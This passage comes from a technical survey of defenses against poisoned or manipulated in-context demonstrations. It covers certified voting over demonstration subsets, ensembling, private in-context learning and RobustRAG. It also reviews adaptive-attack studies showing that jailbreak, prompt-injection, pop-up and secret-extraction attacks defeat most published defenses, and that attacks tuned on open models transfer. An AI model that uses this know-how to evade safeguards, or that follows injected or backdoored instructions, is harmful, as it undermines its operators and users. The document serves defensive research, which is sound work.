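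The voted answer may still be wrong, since the proof only shows that the unaltered examples would have produced the same answer. The defender also has to judge how many examples an attacker could have altered, because the votes can't be used to determine that number. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* adds a condition for triggers.

According to the 2023 paper, partition voting also protects queries that contain a trigger if the trigger has no effect without the poisoned examples. If the backdoor is in the model's weights, the trigger can flip every vote.

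Smaller groups give more votes and therefore a stronger guarantee. The table shows this for 40 examples. The last column gives the average share of prompts that contain at least one manipulated example if an attacker has manipulated ten of the 40, in random positions.

| Examples per prompt | Prompts | Altered examples that a unanimous vote withstands | Prompts affected by ten manipulated examples |
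|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 44% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 92% |

If an attacker controls a quarter of the 40 examples and they are split into groups of four, an average of 70 percent of the prompts will contain at least one manipulated example. If one manipulated example is enough to mislead the model in a short prompt, most of the votes will be wrong, and a single prompt with all 40 examples might do better.

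### Assigning examples to groups

The right assignment rule depends on what the attacker can do. Assignment by position suits a template with fixed slots, where an attacker can rewrite examples but can't add, remove or reorder them. If an attacker could insert an example at the top, it would shift all the others by one place and could change every prompt. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) places a similar restriction on the attacker in a method for training data.

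*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by assigning each training example to a group according to a hash, a number computed from the example's content. Inserting or deleting an example then changes only one group. But altering an example may change its hash and move it to another group, which affects both groups. Each alteration can therefore change two votes, so the lead must exceed 4T, and a vote of 8 to 2 is secure against only one altered example. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can compute the hash from the input alone, and each alteration again affects only one vote.

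A developer who collects examples from several people could also put each person's examples in a separate group. One dishonest contributor would then control only one vote, no matter how many examples they wrote.

### Overlapping subsets

A defender can also vote over many subsets that share examples. Sixteen examples have 1,820 possible subsets of four. If an attacker has poisoned two examples, 1,001 of these subsets contain neither, so a random subset avoids both with probability 0.55. With four poisoned examples, the probability falls to 495/1,820, or 0.27.

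If every clean subset gives the right answer, a vote over all 1,820 four-example subsets of 16 demonstrations withstands two poisoned examples. A vote over four separate prompts of four examples withstands only one, because two can force a 2 to 2 tie. The larger vote takes 455 times as many runs. A random sample of subsets needs fewer, but with two poisoned examples and a sample of 100, there is about an 18 percent chance that the clean subsets won't form a majority.

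Researchers had already tried both options for training data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses random subsets, so its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in a fixed pattern, so its guarantee is exact.

### From training data to prompts

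Levine and Feizi trained a separate image classifier on each part of the training data and let the classifiers vote. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images, or nearly 1 percent of the set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they certified half against only nine such changes.

With demonstrations, the defender needs no extra training, because one model can process all the groups. In-context learning may also suit this approach because it can work from few examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if each voter learns from as few examples as possible. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture and on large datasets, so it gives no figures for a prompt with 40 examples.

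The same votes can give a stronger guarantee against one particular answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calculates how many changes to the training data an attacker needs to make a chosen output win. Suppose the film-review task has a third label, "mixed", and the votes are 8 for "negative", 2 for "positive" and 0 for "mixed". Three altered examples can tie "positive" with "negative", but "mixed" needs four to tie for first place and five to win outright. A defender who mainly fears one harmful answer could use this higher number.

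### Averaging probabilities

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-Context Learning*, split demonstrations into groups to improve accuracy, without testing any attacks. They gave GPT-J six or ten demonstrations on 12 datasets and combined the label probabilities from the groups in three ways. If p_i(y) is the probability of label y with group i, and w_i is the group's weight, the scores are:

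- average: Σ w_i × p_i(y)
- product: Π p_i(y)^(w_i)
- maximum: the largest value of w_i × p_i(y)

With equal weights, the maximum beat a single prompt by a mean of 0.8 points with six demonstrations, and the average beat it by 0.6 points with ten. Weighting each group by its similarity to the query increased the maximum's lead to 2.4 points with six demonstrations and 1.9 with ten. These gains shrank to 1.2 and 0.75 points when the single prompt also placed the most similar examples last.

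Taking the maximum is the most accurate rule in these tests, but it is a poor choice against an attacker because one manipulated prompt that gives its answer a probability of 0.999 can outweigh all the others. Multiplying the probabilities has a similar weakness. If nine prompts give "negative" a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives it a probability of one in a billion, the combined answer is "positive".

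Averaging the probabilities with equal weights is much safer, because each probability lies between 0 and 1. A manipulated prompt can therefore reduce the gap between two labels' summed probabilities by at most two, just as it can with votes, and T manipulated prompts cannot change the answer if the gap exceeds 2T.

Whether averaging or voting gives the stronger guarantee depends on how confident the model is on each prompt. Suppose eight of ten prompts favor "negative" by 0.7 to 0.3 and the other two favor "positive" by the same margin. Voting withstands two altered examples, but averaging withstands only one because the gap in total probability is 2.4. Now suppose six prompts favor "negative" by 0.99 to 0.01 and four favor "positive" by 0.55 to 0.45. Voting withstands no altered examples because the vote is 6 to 4, while averaging withstands two because the gap is 5.48.

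Similarity weights weaken this guarantee. An attacker could write demonstrations that closely resemble the expected queries, which would raise the manipulated group's weight and lower the weights of the other groups.

### Learned weights and noisy examples

Hong, van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of In-Context Learners*, learned the weights instead. Their method splits the demonstrations into k groups, D_1 to D_k, and combines the predictions as

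P(y | D, x) ∝ exp(Σ w_i × log P(y | D_i, x))

It then adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the correct answers in a labeled training set. The language model doesn't change, but the defender needs its output probabilities. A group's weight can be negative, in which case the method treats that group's preference for a label as evidence against that label.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several ways of using 30 demonstrations with Llama 3 8B. The mixtures use the formula above, with either equal or learned weights.

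| Task | One prompt of 30 | Vote, 30 prompts of one | Equal weights, five prompts of six | Learned weights, 30 prompts of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 76.4 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 81.3 |
| Hateful tweets | 53.5 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.5 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Does a passage support a claim? (RTE) | 86.4 | 75.4 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 80.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 82.7 |
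| Do two sentences mean the same? (PAWS) | 78.1 | 65.0 | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |

Voting with one demonstration per prompt did worse than a single prompt on six of the seven tasks. The loss was 1.4 points or less on three tasks, but 11 points on RTE and 13 on PAWS. One demonstration can show only one of the labels, which may be too little for a task that depends on fine distinctions. The mixture with six demonstrations per prompt avoided most of the loss, but a vote over only five prompts could withstand at most two altered demonstrations.

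Hong and colleagues also replaced some of the offensive-tweet demonstrations with film reviews. When 70 percent of the demonstrations were film reviews, accuracy with a single prompt fell from 76.4 to 68.5 percent. With one example per prompt, accuracy fell from 73.4 to 70.8 percent with equal weights and from 81.3 to 80.2 percent with learned weights. Separating the demonstrations therefore reduced the loss in accuracy even with equal weights, and learned weights reduced it further because they were negative on average for the film reviews. In tests with false labels, the method improved accuracy by up to 38 percent.

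The researchers introduced these errors without trying to defeat the method. A poisoned group that behaves normally without its trigger would do well on an ordinary training set and could receive a large positive weight. The formula is also a weighted product, so one extreme probability can dominate the result, and the weights have no size limit. The method also needs trustworthy labeled data, and a defender with enough of it could draw the demonstrations from there.

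### What private in-context learning offers

Research on privacy has led to almost the same procedure. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, consider a hospital that uses patient records as demonstrations and wants to keep users from extracting them. Their method samples some of the records, splits them into separate prompts and takes a vote among the resulting answers. It adds random noise to each answer's vote count before choosing the winner.

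The noise provides differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can affect what comes out. If M is the whole procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and E is any set of outputs, then

P(M(D) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in E) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. For classification, Wu and colleagues used ten prompts of four examples each, the same layout as the film-review example. The table shows the accuracy they reported, in percent, for a small version of GPT-3.

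| Task | No examples | One prompt of four | Vote over ten prompts | Vote with noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 92.0 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 52.6 | 68.8 | 82.2 | 75.5 |
| Question types (TREC) | 23.0 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 24.5 |

Voting greatly improved accuracy on news, though part of the gain may come from using 40 demonstrations instead of four. It also made the results much more consistent. But on product reviews, the model did almost as well without demonstrations. A defender with such a task could leave them out, which would remove any manipulated ones, lower accuracy by 0.3 points and take only one run.

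Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because the inequality holds even when an attacker wrote the record that differs. Suppose the attacker's preferred answer has a 5 percent probability without the attack. With ε = 1, altering one record can raise that to at most e × 5 percent, or about 14 percent, plus δ. With three altered records, the factor grows to e^(3ε) and the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the attacker. The limit for a single answer should be lower than these figures, because Wu and colleagues set ε to cover 10,000 queries together.

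A privacy guarantee doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same when demonstrations are altered, though, and the noise makes the vote less reliable. Suppose the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 2. In a vote of 8 to 2, the answer with fewer votes then wins about 2 percent of the time. Two altered examples can make the vote 6 to 4, which raises that to about 24 percent. Without noise, the answer with more votes would always win. A defender who cares only about manipulation is therefore better off without the noise. Wu and colleagues didn't test their method against manipulated demonstrations.

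*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani et al., 2026) replaces the votes with log-probabilities. The method runs the model once per example, limits each log-probability to a fixed range and adds up the results before sampling an answer. This keeps more information than a vote, and the paper reports accuracy more than 30 points above earlier private methods on average. Limiting the range also fixes the weakness of the product rule, because a single example can no longer lower a label's score without limit. If the range has width γ and the defender leaves out the random sampling, T manipulated examples cannot change an answer whose lead exceeds 2γT.

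### The cost of extra runs

For longer answers, such as summaries of conversations, Wu and colleagues used 100 prompts per query. In *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs*, Flemings, Gan and colleagues (2025) put the computation required at about 100 times that of ordinary in-context learning. Their own method requires less computation. It limits how far each example can move the model's prediction from the one it makes without examples, so it needs only one run per example and one run without examples.

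The factor of 100 comes from comparing 100 prompts of four demonstrations with one prompt of four. The increase is much smaller if the defender would otherwise have put all the demonstrations in one prompt. Suppose each demonstration takes 30 tokens and the instruction and query together take 50. A single prompt with 40 demonstrations has 1,250 tokens, while ten prompts of four have 1,700 in total, or 36 percent more. The model must still generate ten answers instead of one, which adds few tokens for a one-word label but many for a long summary.

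Measured running times for retrieved passages fit this estimate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024; not the BadChain team) compared ten separate runs, one per passage, with a single run on all ten. The separate runs took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long, depending on the task and method.

### Certified results for retrieved passages

RobustRAG, a defense by Xiang and colleagues, is the closest tested counterpart to a certified vote over demonstrations. For multiple-choice questions, it runs the model on each passage separately and takes a majority vote. If an attacker can inject passages but not alter existing ones, each injected passage pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one. The remaining clean passages produce the same votes as before, so the leading answer's margin among them only has to exceed the number of injected passages, not twice that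 number.

When there was no attack, Llama 2 7B with voting over ten passages correctly answered 78 percent of multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. It answered 79 percent correctly with all the passages in a single prompt. The researchers could certify that voting would give a correct answer for 69 percent of the questions with one injected passage, whatever that passage contained.

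Short written answers need another method, because a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers and asks the model to answer again using only those. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, so one malicious passage can't raise an invented name's count to a threshold of two.

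To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords an attacker could add by raising their counts. They then run the model with every combination of these keywords and check that all the final answers are correct. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they treat the certification as failed.

With Mistral 7B, this method got 71 percent of the short answers right without an attack, but its certified accuracy was only 38 percent. Accuracy under the two attacks tested was 72 percent, so either the guarantee is very cautious or the attacks were far from the worst possible. Certified accuracy fell as the number of injected passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. Each figure comes from only 100 questions.

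A developer can't apply the certified figures to individual live answers, because Xiang and colleagues calculated them from clean passages and known correct answers to measure the defense in advance. With the simple vote over demonstrations, however, the defender can check the winning answer's lead for each query as it arrives.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping subsets without running the language model on each one. It computes an embedding for every subset of n passages and looks for the smallest region, centered on one subset's embedding, that contains more than half of the embeddings. The model then answers from the passages in the subset at the center. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, the method reached 71 percent accuracy with an attack success rate of 1 percent when 20 percent of the retrieved passages were poisoned.

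If K is the number of passages and e the number of poisoned ones, the method relies on a majority of clean subsets:

C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. This is the same calculation as for the 16 demonstrations. But two majorities only have to share one member, so the condition guarantees just one clean subset in the region. The central subset could still contain a poisoned passage. Tan and colleagues first write that they don't need clean and poisoned texts to be clearly separate, but later use an assumption of that kind to rule this out.

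PRA-RAG's proof also limits only how far an attack can move the selected embedding. A small move could still change the answer, for example if two passages differ only in a date. The method therefore has good measured results but no certificate for its answers.

There seems to be no published certificate for demonstrations in a language model's prompt. Ghitu and Wicker's review of certified defenses includes FCert, which protects classifiers that learn from a few examples by comparing numerical features, but nothing for prompts. The proof for a simple vote carries over easily, but nobody seems to have reported how often the lead is large enough in practice, or how such a vote performs against poisoned templates like those in the ICLShield tests.

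### Where voting fails

Voting fails when most of the prompts contain effective manipulations. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes all the demonstrations, so there is no clean majority. Splitting the demonstrations across prompts might still help a little, because the attack usually needs many examples. But a few are enough against some models, and the defender would first have to identify the separate examples in the user's text.

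An attack on the query bypasses the defense, since every prompt contains the same query. The false claims and imitated layouts from ICL-Evader could mislead all ten runs in the same way.

Retrieval can also give the attacker a majority of the votes. If demonstrations are retrieved from a large pool, an attacker who adds a few dozen examples that closely resemble the expected queries may fill all eight places in a prompt and control every vote, even though the added examples are a tiny share of the pool. A defender can prevent this by splitting the pool first and retrieving examples from each part separately. If a hash of each example determines its part, an added example can affect only one vote, so three added examples can change at most three votes. However, each part contains fewer examples close to the query, which may lower accuracy.

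Using too few examples per prompt can make each prompt's vote unreliable. The question classifier has six classes, so a prompt of four examples can't include one from each, and the vote in the study by Wu and colleagues was right only 26 percent of the time. A manipulated example also has more influence in a prompt of four examples than in a prompt of 40.

Voting is hardest with long free-text answers, because separate runs will rarely produce the same text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000^100 different texts of 100 tokens. The defender can instead vote on each token and add the winner to every prompt before the next vote. If the winning token's lead exceeds 2T at every step, the attack can't change any of the text, because each vote starts from the same words as it would have without the attack.

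One close vote breaks this chain, and the attacker may then control everything that follows. If each token had an independent 95 percent chance of a large enough lead, only about 8 percent of 50-token answers would be safe throughout. Many of the close votes would be harmless choices between synonyms. Ghitu and Wicker therefore suggest certifying that a specific harmful phrase can't appear, instead of requiring every word to stay the same. The defender then has to list such phrases in advance.

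## Tests against attackers who know the defense

The proof for voting covers every attack within its limit, including attacks by someone who has read the defender's code. For the other defenses for demonstrations, the only evidence is measured success rates, and most of those come from static attacks, which are not adapted to the defense.

Let s(a, D) be the share of test cases in which attack a succeeds against defense D. A static test measures s(a_0, D) for an attack a_0 that someone designed without D in mind. An attacker who knows D can choose from the whole set A of possible attacks, so the rate that matters is

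max over a in A of s(a, D)

The static rate is only a lower bound on this maximum. In the film-review task, a filter that deletes one known trigger phrase would reduce the success rate of attacks with that phrase to zero, but the attacker could switch to any other phrase, which the filter would not delete.

### What a fair test specifies

To test a defense fairly, researchers need to state what the attacker knows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who can see a model's weights and internal states, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who see only its answers. They assume, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works. For defenses against manipulated demonstrations, researchers should also state whether the attacker knows the defender's examples or only the rule for choosing them.

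A test should allow as many tries as a real attacker would have. A user who attempts a jailbreak sees each reply and can try again. Someone who poisons a shared template may be able to publish it only once, but can first test it on a private copy of an open model as often as they like.

Attackers also differ in how much of the prompt they control. Someone who writes a prompt template can choose the wording, order and number of its demonstrations, so a test that lets the attacker change only a few words understates the risk from a malicious template.

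The attacker in the test has to try to get past the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action before the defense raises an alarm. The test should also check that the defended system still performs its task. In *MINE* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in documents, two defenses had low attack success rates only because they removed the text needed to answer the questions. Their accuracy on one dataset fell to 6.2 and 9.8 percent.

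### Twelve defenses retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported new attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, including some that retrain the model.

Two of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special markers, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. An automated search that adapted to each defense raised the rate above 95 percent for both. Sandwiching, like SafeEnd, puts the defender's text late in the prompt, so its failure shows that a late position alone doesn't stop an adaptive attacker.

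A third prompt-based defense, RPO, is even closer to SafeEnd. It adds text that its designers optimized in advance to prevent harmful answers. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against it 98 percent of the time on HarmBench, one of the two sets of requests used to test SafeEnd. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompt-based defenses and the kinds that worked without them.

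Four of the defenses were separate classifiers that screen text for attacks. The attack success rate exceeded 90 percent against three of them and reached 71 percent against the fourth. The attacker had a considerable advantage in these tests because the attacker saw the classifier's verdict and confidence score after every attempt.

Another defense, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden request that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The attack succeeded in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the method and in 95 percent when the attacker knew it fully, so keeping the method secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks.

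More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants collectively succeeded in all. A defense that survives an automated search may therefore still fail against people.

The attackers in these tests had ample resources. Those using reinforcement learning, for example, had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how hard each defense was to break, and they tested different defenses on different benchmarks, so their results can't be used to rank the defenses. They accept that classifiers can still block unsophisticated attackers.

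### An attacker who keeps trying

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested an attacker's persistence more than its knowledge of the defense. The attacker was a language model that tried to extract three secrets from another model's instructions. It saw only the replies and revised its attempts over as many as 500 rounds, with ten attempts in each. The study compared nine configurations, including one with no defense. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

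Five defenses, each used alone, leaked all three secrets in one reply within 300 rounds. Screening the user's input failed first, after 39 rounds, and written security rules failed after 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted 84 rounds, and ranking the instructions above the user's text lasted 247. Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, for 277 rounds or nearly 2,800 attempts. A test of only 25 rounds would have found no complete failures and made all five defenses look much safer.

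Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

The filter and the scoring both check for nearly the same thing, exact text from the instructions, so a reply that revealed a secret in altered form could pass the filter and count as safe. The test shows that code can reliably block exact copies, but it provides little evidence about other leaks.

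Another result doesn't fit the paper's claim that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but even the worst reply scored too low to have contained a secret. At that rate (0.46 percent), a test of 250 independent attempts would find no leak about 32 percent of the time.

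An output filter needs a list of things that must never appear. It works well for passwords but not for the film-review task, because "positive" and "negative" are both legitimate answers and ordinary code can't determine which one is right. It also doesn't suit harmful advice, which has no fixed wording to search for.

### Defensive examples in web agents

The November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues covers web agents, models that click and type on websites for a user. One of the defenses it includes consists of demonstrations. The attacks were ordinary-looking pop-ups that led to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked, including any examples in the prompt, and could test up to ten versions of each page.

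Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against both types of agent in the study. Most of the defenses had hardly worked against the fixed pages either, so this average doesn't measure how much adapting helped the attacks.

One defense that worked on fixed pages puts four demonstrations of cautious reasoning in the prompt. It is called In-Context Defense, but it differs from the method by Wei and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against agents that see only screenshots.

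| Attack | No defense | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Older fixed pop-ups, downloads only | 82.7 | 0.0 |
| New fixed pop-ups | 92.0 | 36.9 |
| New pop-ups adapted to the defense | not reported | 69.8 |

A developer who tested only the older pop-ups would have thought the defense was perfect. That result was partly luck, because the agent still clicked inside 18 of those pop-ups but missed the download button each time.

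The demonstrations protected best against the kind of attack they showed. They included refusals to enter login details, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 46.7 percent of the login tests, compared with about 81 percent of the other tests.

The same defense didn't help agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The fixed pop-ups succeeded 89.3 percent of the time without the demonstrations and 90.9 percent with them, and adapting the pop-ups raised the rate to 95.2 percent.

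An attacker may not need access to the target. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against the demonstrations on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on two other screenshot-only agents with the same defense. The attacks succeeded 92.0 percent of the time on Gemma 4 12B and 82.7 percent on Muse Glimmer 30B, compared with 99.2 and 97.7 percent without the defense. Someone who has only one chance to publish an attack could therefore succeed by testing it on an open model first.

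### Adaptive attacks that failed

Some defenses have survived an adaptive attack. *MINE* describes a filter that removes suspicious passages and reports that it was the only usable defense against an attacker who knew its algorithm and settings. However, the filter's designers also designed the attack, and this test used only one kind of attack.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three adapted attacks on a system that looks up building regulations. None got a planted passage past the full defense. But none did better than the fixed attack on the undefended system, so the adapted attacks may have been weak. In two cases, false claims still reached the prompt through automatically extracted descriptions, which the defense didn't check.

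Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defense never proves it robust. How strongly such a failure supports the defense depends on how hard the testers tried, and a defense's own designers have little incentive to try hard.

### What researchers have tested for demonstrations

In-Context Defense places two refusals before the user's text. Wei and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks, optimized on three open models with full access to the weights and with the refusals already in the prompt. On Vicuna 7B, the refusals lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 95 to 75 percent, a drop of 20 points, compared with 56 points for similar attacks optimized on other models.

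The refusals protected the other two models better, reducing the success of the same adaptive attack from 38 to 20 percent on Llama 2 and from 63 to 24 percent on Qwen. But these figures may overstate the protection. Nasr and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' paper as an example of testing a defense with a general-purpose attack that was not redesigned for it. Wei and colleagues also ran the attack for only 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number.

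The table compares this test with tests of other defenses. "Fixed attacks" means the main results come from attacks designed without taking the defense into account.

| Defense | Study | What the attacker knew | Models | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations for a backdoored model | Mo and colleagues | The training data, but not the added examples | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Flan-T5-large | Fixed attacks |
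| Clean demonstrations beside manipulated ones | Zhou and colleagues | The weights, but not the added examples | OPT-6.7B, Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 13B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed attacks |
| ICLShield | Ren and colleagues | The poisoned demonstrations, but not the defense | 11 open models with up to 66 billion parameters, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | None |
| In-Context Defense | Wei and colleagues | The weights and the refusals, in the adaptive test | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B; GPT-4 in other tests | Yes |
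| SafeEnd | Chen and colleagues | The model's replies, but not the refusal | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others | None by an attacker who knew the refusal |
| DARD | Yu and colleagues | The model's outputs | Llama 2 7B | Partly: standard attacks on the defended model |
| ICL-Evader's combined defenses | He, Huang and colleagues | The general form of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed attacks |
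| Attacked rows in models for tables | Djilani and colleagues | The weights and the context | TabPFNv2, TabICL | Yes |
| Perplexity filter | Chen and colleagues | Not the filter | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | None |
| Voting over separate subsets | No published test on manipulated demonstrations | – | – | Unnecessary within the proven limit |

The three studies from 2025 and 2026 concern jailbreaks, injected instructions and stolen secrets. They apply most directly to refusal demonstrations, where the attacker is in almost the same position and can write the user's message, see the replies and try again. SafeEnd is especially exposed because it uses the same refusal for every model and query, and the paper prints it in full. Two of its tests used attacks that develop over a conversation, but neither targeted the refusal. Chen and colleagues themselves call for tests with "more adaptive adversaries".

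The evidence is less direct for poisoned templates. The attacker's demonstrations have to work on queries that nobody has written yet, and a backdoor must also leave ordinary answers correct. These constraints rule out many attacks, so knowing the defense might help the attacker less than it does in a jailbreak. Nobody seems to have measured this. A first step would be to repeat the tests of ICLShield with an attacker who knows how ICLShield selects clean examples and can choose the poisoned ones accordingly.

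### What each family assumes

Defenses that add examples to the prompt work best if the attacker doesn't know the examples. Cryptography also depends on secrets, but a key is easy to replace and a nearly correct guess is useless. A developer can make the examples similarly replaceable by drawing new ones for every query, as Mo and colleagues did with random selection. But if most draws have a similar effect on the model, an attack that beats a typical draw will also beat most others.

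Methods that select or remove demonstrations by a score rely on that score being trustworthy. ICLShield computes both of its scores from the poisoned prompt, and leave-one-out scores also depend on the model's response to the attacker's text. A separate, trusted model that checks each example individually is harder to influence, but the attacks in the October 2025 study fooled the classifier and the main model at once.

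Perplexity filters, and to some extent paraphrasing, assume that manipulated text looks unusual, so an attacker who knows this has a reason to write fluently. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* that attacks with only a few demonstrations overcame several defenses, including perplexity filtering. Newer detectors that consider context have a similar weakness. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that its detector became clearly less effective under adaptive attacks. Defenses that restrict the whole system seemed more robust in the same tests, but on one benchmark they let the agent complete very few ordinary tasks.

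Voting assumes a clean majority. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes voting defenses for training data that similarly assume only a small share of the samples is poisoned. This assumption can be false, but it concerns only how much the attacker can change. The other families of defenses also need assumptions about how a model will react to new text, and no one can test every possible text.

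A theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a vote among several models that all read the same input. If more than half of them keep giving the same answer under every permitted change to that input, the vote keeps that answer too. Showing that those models are this stable is difficult. A defender who instead votes across prompts built from separate subsets of demonstrations doesn't have to show this, because the attack leaves the clean prompts unchanged.

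*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates proof from measurement in a similar way. It proves a limit on which actions a system can authorize, which is possible because the limit applies outside the model. Adaptive attacks failed to get an action authorized in all 12 attempts, but this result adds little to the proof. The same system's defense against misleading text stopped 94 percent of static attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones. According to the paper, this kind of defense can be improved but never guaranteed.

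A vote may still help when the attacker exceeds the proven limit. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10 percent of a set of training examples, divided the set into 20 parts and took a vote among models trained on the separate parts. If the altered examples were spread at random, nearly every part would have contained some, so the proof would have guaranteed nothing. Yet in tests with OLMo-1B on three topics, the attack succeeded at most 3 percent of the time with the vote, compared with 9 to 47 percent for a single model. But the attack was not adapted to the vote, so voting still needs adaptive tests beyond its proven limit, like any other defense.

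## Comparison with retraining the model

A developer with a set of labeled film reviews can put them in the prompt as demonstrations or use them to fine-tune the model. If the developer puts them in the prompt, retraining could still make the model harder to mislead with manipulated demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the reviews instead removes the need for demonstrations that an attacker could alter. But an attacker may have written some of the reviews, so the fine-tuned classifier needs its own defenses.

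Comparing prompt defenses with retraining raises two separate questions. One is whether retraining can make a model resist manipulated demonstrations. The other is whether defenses in the prompt protect in-context learning as well as a fine-tuned classifier's defenses protect the classifier.

### What retraining can do that a prompt can't

Training can use far more attacked examples than a prompt can hold. DARD, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the pool of demonstrations, had more than 16,000 such inputs. Adversarial training could use all of them, but DARD could show the model only eight demonstrations per query.

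A developer can also inspect training data once and take as long as necessary. A many-shot jailbreak arrives with the user's query, so any check has to run on every query and finish before the model answers. Demonstrations in a fixed template are an exception, because the developer can check them in advance.

Retraining usually adds no computation to a query, whereas a defense in the prompt makes every query longer. But it can take many queries for retraining to save as much time as it took. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one kind of safety fine-tuning took 4.2 hours, while SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a query with 64 harmful examples. At that rate, SafeEnd's total delay reaches 4.2 hours after about 300,000 queries. This comparison is rough because training may need more hardware than answering queries.

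### SafeEnd and safety fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd, which appends one refusal demonstration to the attacker's text, with MTSA and MUSE, two fine-tuning methods that train models to stay safe in conversations of several turns. MTSA uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. MUSE uses direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages except for the benchmark score and training time.

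| Measure | No defense | MTSA | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of eight tests | 76.7 | 33.3 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Average benchmark score | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| Safe questions refused (XSTest) | 9.0 | not reported | 28.0 | 9.2 |
| Everyday questions refused (OKTest) | 8.0 | not reported | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| Extra training time | – | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours | none |

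The individual SafeEnd results average 2.3 percent, not the 2.8 percent the paper gives, but the gap to the fine-tuned models is very large with either figure. SafeEnd also lowered the benchmark score less, and MUSE made the model refuse about three times as many of the safe questions in XSTest.

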